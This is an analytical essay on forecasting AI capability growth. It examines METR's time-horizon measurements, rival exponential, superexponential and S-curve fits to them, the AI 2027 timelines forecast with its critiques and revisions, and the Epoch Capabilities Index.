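These series reflect a feedback loop in which better models earn more revenue, the revenue pays for more computing power, and the computing power is used to train better models. Kurzweil left this feedback out when he assumed that spending grows at a fixed rate. Most forecasts of an intelligence explosion rely on a different loop, in which AI does the research itself. Growing revenue could make capability accelerate even if AI contributed nothing to research.

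Timing can help separate the two. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so most of the computing power that this year's revenue pays for will arrive later. An AI company can rent existing capacity sooner if others are willing to give it up, and software improvements don't require new data centres. If capability speeds up within months while training compute stays on its fivefold trend, better algorithms are a more likely cause than money, although people may have found those algorithms without much help from AI. Data on inputs such as compute are therefore most useful as a control. They can't show that research feedback exists, but faster capability growth is much weaker evidence for it when compute growth speeds up too. A single unusually large training run can speed up both, and Todd suspected that such a run explained part of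 Anthropic's jump in spring 2026.

Todd also suggests watching the price of renting chips. If AI systems could do the work of employees, the rent for a chip that runs them should rise towards what the employees earn. He put the rent of an Nvidia H100 at about $2 an hour and typical American office wages at about $50. Rents had been falling about 30% a year, but in the four months before he wrote they rose 30%. The rise shows that demand outgrew supply, but not where the demand came from. Customers buying coding tools would have raised rents just as much as AI companies automating their own research.

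OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents is closer to the research loop itself than the other inputs are. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that this use, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. At that rate it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so it must slow down soon. The figure measures how much AI labour goes into research, but the feedback exponent depends on how much that labour speeds up the research, which can't be worked out from the value of the computing used.

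## METR's time horizon: rival curves through the same points

METR's time horizon measures what AI models can do, in hours of human work, whereas computing power and spending measure what companies put into them. METR publishes the underlying results, so outsiders have fitted exponentials, hyperbolas and S-curves to much the same points. Their forecasts range from an early plateau to a singularity on a date that has already passed.

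### From timed tasks to a trend

METR starts with tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score as passed or failed. Its Time Horizon 1.1 set, introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks: 66 small programming steps, 157 longer problems, and five machine-learning research projects that should each take an expert about eight hours.

METR times professionals on each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that a task typically gets about four attempts. For the 29% of tasks with no usable timing, METR uses an expert's estimate instead. The people METR hires have no prior knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or a freelancer could finish in two hours, as METR explains in *Task-Completion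 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

Each model attempts each task about six to eight times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the model's chance of success on a task that takes people a time t:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it passed about a third every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

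Finally, METR plots the horizons of record-setting models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. The earlier steps do not use release dates, so the method does not force the points to fall on a line.

### Seven months, four months, 3.6 months

In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019. It noted that the pace might have risen in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months, but only six models supported this. In August, ryan_greenblatt (2025) separated the two most recent years in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. *metr time horizons now 10x year* summarises the new estimates from the January 2026 revision. METR's latest estimate is in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

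| Published | Models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months |
| August 2025 (ryan_greenblatt) | 2024 only | 6.1 months |
| August 2025 (ryan_greenblatt) | 2025 only | 4.4 months |
| January 2026 | 2024 and 2025 | 4 months |
| January 2026 | 2025 only | 3 months |
| November 2026 | recent models, new tasks | 3.6 months |

The doubling time fell from seven months to four mostly because the two figures cover different periods. The seven-month figure is an average over six years, of which the four-month figure covers only the last two. The table shows that the pace rose at some point, but not whether it rose once or keeps rising. The timing is also unclear, because the best-fitting kink in METR's data is in early 2024, whereas in the August figures most of the speed-up comes in 2025.

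To see whether the pace rose again during 2026, one can compare January's doubling time of four months with November's 3.6 months. Suppose both trends start in 2024. A trend line gives roughly the pace at the middle of its period, and November's ten extra months of data move that middle five months later. If growth is exponential, the doubling time should still be four months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, as in the superexponential case of *AI 2027*, it should be 3.5 months.

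The published figure is closer to the hyperbola's prediction, but the two predictions differ by only about two weeks, and the estimates are much less precise than that. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates 4.3 months from the January data, with a 95% range of 3.7 to 5.1. The November figure also comes from a different set of tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones.

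### When the tasks or the method change

A change of tasks can alter the trend even if no model improves. The January revision removed some flawed tasks and, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also lowered the horizon of GPT-4's November 2023 version from nine minutes to four, which makes later growth look faster. If the horizons of all models from that time had fallen by the same proportion while those of late 2025 models stayed the same, a doubling time of 5.4 months would have become 4.3. The real effect was smaller, because the original GPT-4 only dropped from five minutes to four.

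The choice of success curve also affects the estimated horizon, and can lower it when a model's results improve. In its March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, METR edited the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. For a strong model, the logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. When the model fails a few of them, the fitted curve becomes flatter and reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, which shortened the horizon.

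Fitting other reasonable success curves changed Opus 4.6's estimated horizon by a factor of about 1.5. The version that best predicted results on held-out tasks used the same slope for every model. Nguyen and Fithian also found that a shared slope predicted results more accurately than METR's separate slopes on 11 of their 12 measures.

These choices have much less effect on the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves changed far more. Counting failed human attempts, for example, raised them by 28–47%. This makes sense because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor moves the line on a logarithmic plot up or down without tilting or bending it. The slope could still be biased if METR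 gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the recorded times for those tasks too short. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of 12 hours, which implies a doubling every two months. Leaving out the public tasks lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to just over seven hours and lengthens the doubling time to almost five months, assuming Opus 4.5's horizon stays about the same. Four machine-learning research tasks account for most of the change. Opus 4.5 passed them between 0% and 50% of the time, and Opus 4.6 passed them at least 86% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, so the improvement may well be real, but four tasks are weak evidence that progress is accelerating.

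Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard tasks are for AI. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty for AI and compared it with the time the task takes people. Difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises at all. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed the 2-to-30-minute range soon after the suspected trend break. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 4 minutes in March 2024, and GPT-5 was past 2 hours by August 2025. Part of the apparent speed-up may therefore come from the uneven scale. But beyond 30 minutes, models had to improve faster to keep up the same doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend.

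### A singularity that has already passed

In 2025, a LessWrong user fitted the hyperbola C/(t*−t)^q to METR's data. The date t*, when the fitted horizon becomes infinite, depended almost entirely on q. It was 6 November 2025 for q = 1, 6 May 2026 for q = 2, and 15 November 2026 for q = 3. All three dates have passed.

The fit kept improving until q reached 40, where the feedback exponent is 1.025 and the curve is practically an exponential. The user nevertheless limited q to 3, partly because the corresponding exponents in physics are usually close to 1. The predicted imminent singularity therefore came from that limit. Separately, mismatched error measures had made the hyperbola look better than the exponential.

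The user who corrected that mismatch also found that a double exponential was almost indistinguishable from the exponential by eye, and that an S-curve had a lower error than either. METR had also fitted a hyperbola to the models released up to March 2025, and found that the exponential fit much better. That is evidence against a hyperbola across the whole series since 2019, but it is little evidence against a gentle acceleration that began recently.

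### The human-relative horizon

METR's measure requires the same success rate, usually 50%, at every task length. But people also fail long tasks. The fitted success rate of the contractors METR timed falls to 50% for 98-minute tasks and 22% for 16-hour tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore proposes a different horizon, the longest task on which a model is more reliable than these people.

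If a is a curve's height at one minute, in log-odds, and b is how much it drops with each doubling of task length, the two curves cross at

log₂H = (a_model − a_human) / (b_model − b_human)

GPT-5's human-relative horizon is about 4.5 hours, twice its 50% horizon. The human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. Its growth also looked hyperbolic, with Akaike weights (shares of support calculated from AIC scores, adding up to 1) of 0.99 for the hyperbola and 0.01 for the exponential. For METR's 50% horizon, the weights were nearly equal, at 0.45 and 0.55. Both results leave out GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the post warns that they are sensitive to which AI models are included.

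The fitted hyperbola becomes infinite on 2 September 2026. Better human performance would delay that date only slightly, to April 2027 if people could do 80% of the 16-hour tasks.

METR's measurements gave Claude Opus 4.5 a human-relative horizon of 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years, compared with 440 minutes for the previous leader. The post advises against taking the figure literally and shows that it is very sensitive to human success rates. If people could pass half of the 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, Opus 4.5's horizon would be 36 minutes, slightly less than its predecessor's 39.

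This kind of blow-up needs no feedback. The horizon becomes infinite when the model's success curve is parallel to the human one, because the denominator is then zero, and a slope that improves at a perfectly steady pace would get there. Reaching that point means that a model is ahead of some underpaid or poorly motivated contractors at every length, if one extends both curves far beyond the longest task anyone has tried. (METR itself says that the contractors lacked proper incentives on long tasks.)

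It also depends on the slope, which is the least reliable part of METR's fit. A model that fails a few easy tasks gets a flatter curve, closer to the human one, and so a longer human-relative horizon. Opus 4.5 was somewhat less reliable on short tasks than the GPT-5 models. Using one slope for all models predicts held-out results better, and it makes the denominator the same for every model. A steady rise in *a* then produces ordinary exponential growth, so the evidence for a blow-up disappears.

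### An S-curve with a ceiling of four and a half hours

Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve to 15 record-setting models, the latest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point is 6 June 2025, and its ceiling is twice its height on that date. GPT-5 came out two months later with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The curve typically misses the data by only about five minutes and was lower in June than at GPT-5's release, so its ceiling can't be much above four and a half hours.

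Claude Opus 4.5, released within days of the last model in the fit, reached 4 hours 49 minutes. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, the same month the paper appeared, and even the bottom of its 95% range, 5.3 hours, is above the S-curve's ceiling. The S-curve's forecast failed despite its close fit to past data. Ge and colleagues reported a mean squared error of 27 (in minutes squared) for it, by far the lowest of the curves they reported, against 340 for METR's exponential, but warned that the comparison was unfair because each fit minimised a different kind of error.

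Their other model is harder to refute. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic ability of language models and one for reasoning, the step-by-step thinking that OpenAI introduced with its o1 model in 2024. The curve for basic ability has its inflection point in November 2024, and the curve for reasoning has its in June 2026. On this view, progress can look exponential as long as a new technology takes off whenever an older one flattens, and growth stops when no new one arrives.

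The two-part forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. Five months later there is no sign of a plateau. In Newsroom America's account of the November update, some capabilities are still improving exponentially. A defender of the forecast could reply that a third technology has arrived, and the time horizon series would not contradict that. Unless someone says in advance how many S-curves there are and when each will flatten, the idea that progress is made up of S-curves is compatible with almost any growth record.

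METR objects to S-curves because, without a slowdown to fit, small changes in the data can move the estimated ceiling enormously.

### Four curves that fit equally well

METR first estimates each model's horizon and then fits a trend to the estimates as if they were exact. Its success curve also treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* combines the estimation and trend fitting in one step, using item response theory, which exam designers developed to estimate student ability and question difficulty together.

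In this model, a task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of its human time, plus a random amount for each task, and a model's ability follows a curve over release dates. A straight line in ability corresponds to an exponential horizon. The analysis then tries four curves for ability. The table gives the mean date at which the 50% horizon reaches one month and 125 years, with 95% ranges. (The AI Futures Project has used 125 years as the level at which AI could fully automate coding.)

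| Ability over time | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (exponential horizon) | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic (superexponential) | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power of time (either) | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
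| Saturating (S-curve) | almost never | almost never |

All four curves fit about equally well. Their leave-one-out scores differ by at most about six points, and their predicted success rates match the actual ones about equally closely. But the quadratic curve reaches a one-month horizon ten months before the linear curve, and a 125-year horizon 31 months before it. The gap widens because, over the roughly ten and a half doublings between those horizons, the linear curve takes 4.4 months per doubling and the quadratic averages 2.4. The data stop at horizons of a few hours, so no measurements directly cover that range.

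Each range in the table assumes that its curve is correct. The linear curve's 95% range excludes 2030, for instance, but that is a reason to rule out 2030 only if we already know that growth is exponential. The ranges are also too narrow because, as the post acknowledges, it treats the recorded human times as exact.

The quadratic and power curves bend upward but stay finite at every date. The post's other curve has a true singularity, a date at which it becomes infinite. The data hardly moved that date from its prior, the range assumed beforehand, so a date derived from such a fit mostly reflects that assumption.

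The power curve can bend either way, and its fit favours an upward bend. By itself, that would be modest evidence of acceleration, but the saturating curve bends the other way and fits about as well.

In the comments, a METR researcher pointed out that the post had used only the newer Time Horizon 1.1 results, although the series goes back to GPT-2 in 2019. The researcher expected data from the earlier models to rule out most of the curves, leaving the straight line and perhaps a power curve that bends slightly upward. When the post's author refitted all four curves to the full series, their scores moved closer together, to within about three points.

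In the longer series, the models before Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) create a visible kink that a single smooth curve has trouble following. The natural candidate would be a broken exponential, meaning a one-off increase in an otherwise steady growth rate. The author considered one with a break around the time of o1 but never fitted it because the computations took too long. The comparison therefore leaves out the rival that matters most for the feedback question, and the four curves fit about equally well partly because they all miss the same kink.

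*metr time horizons now 10x year* explains the increase this way. Companies had begun to scale up reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, but they could not keep scaling it for long before it took up a large part of their computing budgets. The post forecast a return to slower doublings in 2026 or 2027.

METR's staff and the author also disagreed about the 80% horizon. The reanalysis put it at about 5 minutes for the newest model, apparently Opus 4.5, against METR's 42, because a random task of a given length can be much harder than a typical one. A statistician who works with METR replied that a similar Bayesian model of their own gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, and suspected that the reanalysis had counted errors in estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. The disagreement matters a great deal for estimating what today's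 models can do reliably, but it matters little for the shape of the trend, since the correction mostly shifts the whole curve.

### Too few long tasks

Rival curves differ most at the end of the series, where METR's measurements are weakest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% range for Opus 4.6's time horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress if each doubling takes four months, so it is compatible with both a slowdown and a sharp acceleration.

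The range is so wide because few tasks are hard enough. According to METR's *february 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. Time Horizon 1.1 added longer tasks, but none takes more than 30 hours. The statistician who works with METR recalled that people had been timed on only about five of the 30 longest. When a model passes most of the available tasks, the task length at which it is estimated to succeed half the time depends on how the fitted curve extends beyond them. METR's test with the short tasks showed that this part of the curve changes easily.

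METR warns that time horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. It added the warning on 8 May 2026, when it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the last model in the Time Horizon 1.1 series. METR's page lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the recent models without a horizon estimate.

Even perfect coverage up to 16 hours might not have been enough to distinguish superexponential from exponential growth. A hyperbola could start at Claude 3 Opus's time horizon of 4 minutes and first double in 4 months, with each later doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. It would reach 16 hours in 23 months, when its doubling time would be 1.7 months. But the best-fitting exponential would typically stay within 18% of it over that whole range. With 15 models and a scatter of half a doubling, a standard test would detect the acceleration less than half the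 time.

Longer tasks would extend the range, but timing people on them takes a lot of work. Replacing the 31 longest tasks with 100-hour ones and having four people do each would take 12,400 hours, or about six years of full-time work for one person. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, the length of the tasks must double at the same rate.

In its November update, METR tried to cover some of what automatic scoring misses. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's researchers found none of them useful. Automating AI research would require the judgement to do this kind of work as well as programming skill, so even a clear acceleration in the time horizon would not show that AI had begun to speed up research by the same amount.

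## Forecasts that chose a curve, scored against later measurements

Forecasters who want a date have to choose a growth curve before there is enough data to know which one is right. The best-known example is the timelines supplement to *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. It stated its growth assumptions as numbers and extrapolated METR's time horizon far beyond the longest tasks anyone had tested. Its forecast can now be partly checked against measurements of later models.

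### What the forecast assumed

Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, only much faster and more cheaply. Their simpler method starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and simulates how long the horizon will take to reach the length a superhuman coder needs. Lifland estimated that length at 10 years of human work, and Jurkovic at a month and a half.

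Each simulation uses a doubling time, typically about 4.5 months, and one of three curves. On the exponential curve, the doubling time stays constant. On the superexponential curve, used in 45% of Lifland's simulations and 40% of Jurkovic's, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. On the third curve, used in 10% of simulations, each doubling takes 10% longer than the last. The table below shows the first two curves from March 2025, using the 4.5-month doubling time.

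| Date | 80% horizon, exponential | 80% horizon, superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 32 minutes | 33 minutes |
| December 2025 | 60 minutes | 65 minutes |
| December 2026 | 6.3 hours | 16 hours |
| December 2027 | 40 hours | 1,500 hours |
| December 2028 | 256 hours | infinite |

The bend barely changes the curve in the first year, but it makes the forecast dates much earlier. The horizon reaches Lifland's threshold of 10 years in April 2031 on the exponential and in April 2028 on the superexponential. It reaches Jurkovic's threshold of a month and a half in December 2028 on the exponential and in August 2027 on the superexponential.

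These dates leave out AI's help with research. The simulations add it to every path, so even the option labelled exponential accelerates over calendar time. With that help and some smaller adjustments, Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was August 2027. Lifland trusted a second method more, which gave December 2028. It adds up the time needed to cross further gaps, such as working without feedback, and depends less on the shape of the horizon curve. After allowing for what both methods might miss, Lifland's overall median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028.

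### An infinite horizon at a finite level of skill

The faster doublings since 2024 were one reason for including the bend, but the more important reason was conceptual. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, which explains it most fully, argues that if AI eventually becomes better than people at tasks of every length, "the trend must shoot to infinity in finite time". No task would then be too long for the AI, so its horizon would be infinite after a finite amount of effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms). An exponential is finite at every finite point, so the horizon would have to grow faster than an exponential somewhere along the way.

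As with the human-relative horizon, the blow-up comes from the unit of measurement and requires no feedback. Let s be a model's skill, which rises at a steady pace, and s* the level at which AI can do tasks of any length. A horizon of 1/(s*−s) becomes infinite when s reaches s*, even though skill keeps rising at the same pace. Consistent with this, AI Futures Project expects the Epoch Capabilities Index to rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, and says the horizon behaves differently because it compares AI with people.

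Whether the horizon can become infinite also depends on how it is defined. Under METR's definition, an AI has a finite 50% horizon if its success rate keeps falling towards zero as tasks get longer, even if it beats people at every length. AI Futures Project instead asks whether an AI can complete everything that people can, at a high enough success rate and within limits on time and computing. Under that definition the horizon can become infinite, but only if the success rate stops falling.

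A physicist commenting on AI Futures Project's argument objected that a superhuman AI needs only a time horizon longer than a person's working life, perhaps 40 years for a software engineer. The objection is a good one, because exponential growth alone, doubling the horizon every four months, would take it from 16 hours to 40 working years in about four years.

Even if the horizon must become infinite, the argument doesn't say when the bend will become visible. Consider a horizon that grows as

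H = H₀ · 2^(3t) / (1 − t/10)

where t is in years. It becomes infinite after ten years. The doubling time starts at 3.8 months and is still 3.6 months halfway through, which no existing test could tell from an exponential. Only a year before the end has it fallen to 2.7 months. Someone could accept the infinite-horizon argument completely and still forecast exponential growth for most of the decade.

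A forecast of an early bend needs a reason why each doubling of task length would soon become easier for AI. AI Futures Project argues that going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks depends more on general skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, than going from one minute to two does. An AI that acquires those skills can use them on tasks of any length. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* applies a similar argument to large software tasks whose results are easy to check. An AI that can keep noticing and fixing its mistakes has no obvious limit on the length of such tasks it can complete, and Redwood Research thinks that horizons on them are already growing superexponentially.

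In a simple model, error recovery can produce either hyperbolic or exponential growth in the time horizon, depending on how the share of missed mistakes falls. If an AI makes λ fatal mistakes per hour of human work, it completes a t-hour task with probability e^(−λt), and its 50% horizon is 0.69/λ. If it catches a share c of those mistakes in time, the horizon becomes 0.69/(λ(1−c)). If c starts at 50% and rises by 10 percentage points with each new AI, the horizon follows a hyperbola and becomes infinite at the fifth step. If the share of missed mistakes instead halves each time, from 50% to 25% to 12.5%, the horizon doubles at each step and never becomes infinite.

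In Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra gives a more specific reason for an early bend. People can hardly split a one-hour debugging job, but they can split a month-long project, and they almost always split one that takes years. An AI that reliably does 80-hour tasks might therefore manage projects of any size by dividing them among copies of itself. One of Cotra's colleagues at METR proposed measuring tasks by how long a large team would need, instead of one person. The two measures roughly agree up to about 20 hours. Beyond that, the solo measure could become superexponential while the team measure does not. Cotra doubts that splitting up projects will fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. Still, researchers can use the idea to decide where to look for the bend, although METR's first series of tasks barely reached that far.

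### Two critiques and a concession

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the forecast, objecting in part that with the central parameters the curve becomes infinite after 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, whatever the starting horizon. A model with a horizon of one nanosecond would reach infinity on the same day as one with a horizon of 15 minutes. In their supplement, Lifland and Jurkovic now advise anyone who starts from a much shorter horizon to also give the superexponential a lower probability. That is sensible, but it makes the 10% reduction in each doubling time a judgement about where AI stands now rather than a general law of how horizons grow.

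titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable parameters. The fits were almost equally good, but by 2030 one horizon was infinite and the other was a few months. AI Futures Project agreed that many curves fit, and said that this part of the critique would have suited its own blog.

A coding error unrelated to the bend made the simulated speed-up from AI, which was supposed to increase gradually, rise too early. In an example where the speed-up goes from 1.1 to 8.5, it should have been 1.87 at the halfway point, but the code gave 3.06. Fixing this moved the median by about nine months. Lifland's revision of May 2025 had already added 18 months, mostly through a better treatment of diminishing returns to research. It also replaced the fixed 45% probability with one that starts at 25% and rises as the horizon lengthens, which accounted for about five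 of those months. Together, the corrections moved Lifland's median in the simpler method from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, thought it unreasonable to give more than about 5% to a superexponential fit to METR's 50% horizons. Lifland mostly agreed about the data, but replied that the group had included the superexponential option for conceptual reasons. The group later said it should have given the superexponential more than the original 45%.

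Theory is a legitimate basis for a probability, especially when the data are inconclusive. But the forecast looked like an extrapolation of METR's trend, and a reader could easily mistake the 45% for a measure of how well the curve fit the data. titotal thought people shouldn't base life decisions on a model without strong theory or empirical validation. AI Futures Project answered that the alternative is intuition alone. Someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about when AI will arrive, even if they never put a number on it.

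### August 2025 to December 2026

GPT-5's 80% horizon in August 2025 provides almost no evidence on whether growth is exponential or superexponential. It was about 25 minutes, slightly below the little over half an hour that both curves give for that month under the central parameters of the *AI 2027* forecasting model. Some readers took the result as strong evidence against superexponential growth because the superexponential line on the graph published with *AI 2027* was heading for about four hours by the end of the year. That line was wrong and did not come from the model.

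In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored the horizon again in February. It had moved at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run matching the scenario, but only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty graph. By the first score, the forecast succeeded on pace, but this is hardly evidence for its shape because the two central curves were only five minutes apart in December 2025.

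Cotra's forecast, by contrast, was too low. On 14 January 2026, when the longest 50% horizon was about five hours, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a middle range of 15 to 40. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, and Cotra had added a little in case the recent speed-up was real. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, so more than half of the expected doublings had happened within weeks. Even at the old pace of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would reach about 32 hours by December. Cotra concluded that the forecast was much too conservative and now expected more than 100 hours.

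Because the estimate for Opus 4.6 was so uncertain, Cotra gave more weight to its results on long tasks. Of 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. This shows that Cotra's assumed pace was too slow, but not that an exponential was the wrong shape, since one that doubled every four months would have gone from 12 hours to 68 by December.

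By December 2026, *AI 2027*'s two central curves differ by a factor of about 2.5, enough for a useful test. But METR's original series ended in May because its tasks had become too easy. The best substitute is the doubling time of 3.6 months that METR estimated in November from its new tasks. Between March 2025 and November 2026, the central superexponential would have averaged exactly 3.6 months, while the central exponential assumed 4.5 months. The estimate fits the central superexponential better, but it doesn't rule out exponential growth, because the forecast's range for the initial doubling time was 2.5 to 9 months, and a constant 3.6 months is well inside that range.

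### Grading the whole scenario

*AI 2027* also predicted revenue, benchmark scores and computing power. Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the pace of each measure with the scenario's, and put the aggregate for 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July 2026 they raised it to around 75% as more data came in.

Individual results vary widely. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose only to 74.5%, a gain less than a fifth as large as predicted. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. The aggregate also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions into categories before averaging; without that grouping, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%.

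The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflects measures with little direct connection to what AI can do in practice, such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. AI's speed-up of software research, which matters most for an intelligence explosion, was at only 17% of its predicted level. Lifland and Kokotajlo attributed the shortfall mainly to having overestimated the speed-up at the start of 2025.

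A single pace for the whole scenario can't test the shape of its curve, because saying that reality is moving at 65% of the predicted speed assumes that it follows the same path more slowly. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at this pace the scenario's 2027 takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Their calculation still includes the takeoff, so it assumes the acceleration that the early data could not confirm.

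### One parameter in the revised model

In December 2025 the group replaced the old simulations, which extended the horizon directly over time, with the AI Futures Model. The new model simulates the growth of effective compute, including AI's contribution to research, and calculates the horizon from that. It then forecasts when AI will reach the Automated Coder milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

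The model still allows superexponential growth, through a setting for how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon gets. When the setting is below 1, each doubling needs less progress than the one before. One reader set it to 1, which makes the horizon exponential in effective compute, and the model's forecast for the Automated Coder was then 2042. In February 2026, Lifland's own median forecast was in the early 2030s and Kokotajlo's was 2029.

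The table shows why the setting matters so much. It gives the time for the horizon to grow from 16 hours to 125 working years (the group's earlier threshold for automating coding), assuming the first doubling takes four months and effective compute grows steadily.

| Progress needed, relative to the previous doubling | Time to 125 years |
|---|---|
| 1 (exponential) | 56 months |
| 0.95 | 41 months |
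| 0.90 | 31 months |
| 0.85 | 24 months |

In the full model, the gap is larger because computing power and research staff grow more slowly in later years, so a path that needs more progress must make much of it at a slower pace.

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the two forecasters' median arrival dates for AGI, here meaning AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

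| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland's median became about four years later over nine months, while the measured horizon grew about as fast as in the typical model run. Lifland attributed the change to corrections to the old model, evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down, and early results from the new model. The forecasts then began to move earlier again. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months, and Lifland's became earlier by a similar amount.

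By August 2026, the group considered coding uplift, or how much AI speeds up a company's programmers, a better guide than the horizon. The forecasters agreed more closely about how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide than about what horizon it would need, and they expected the uplift curve to bend less than the horizon curve.

### The November update

METR's report on progress at Anthropic was the largest reason for the November 2026 update. Lifland and colleagues inferred from it that AI was speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold. This put the measure five months ahead of *AI 2027*, though earlier in the year it had been one of the furthest behind. Less than three months before the update, the probability of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November had been under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

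They responded with several methods, some much simpler than the model. The table gives their dates for an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers.

| Method | Date | Includes further speed-up from AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste (skill at choosing what to try), in a straight line | July or September 2027 | No |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | late 2027 | No |
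| Staff's own estimates of their speed-up, as an exponential | mid-2028 | No |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 | Yes |

The first three dates don't require growth to accelerate further. If the recent pace is real and continues, the forecast comes out at 2027 or 2028. These dates also don't depend on the infinite-horizon argument, so someone who rejected *AI 2027*'s superexponential curve could still accept most of the update.

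The earliest date is less secure. To get it, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures in which AI's speed-up matched 1.7 in November. The model had given such a speed-up a very low probability, so the remaining futures are unusual, and many already have AI with good research judgement. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May makes the forecast later, because it rules out many of the futures in which the speed-up was growing fastest. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had been so wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

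## The Epoch Capabilities Index: a smooth curve or a change of slope

Epoch AI computes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from 41 benchmarks and can add harder ones as models approach full marks, so the index can run for longer than METR's original series did. The ECI's growth rate roughly doubled in 2024, but it is much less clear whether the rate has risen since.

### What a point means

The index uses item response theory, the method from exam design that others have applied to METR's tasks. It can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link their tests. If most models do worse on benchmark B than on benchmark A, 60% on B is a better result than 60% on A. Ho and colleagues fit all the model capabilities and benchmark difficulties together, without using release dates or computing power, so nothing in the method forces scores to rise steadily over time.

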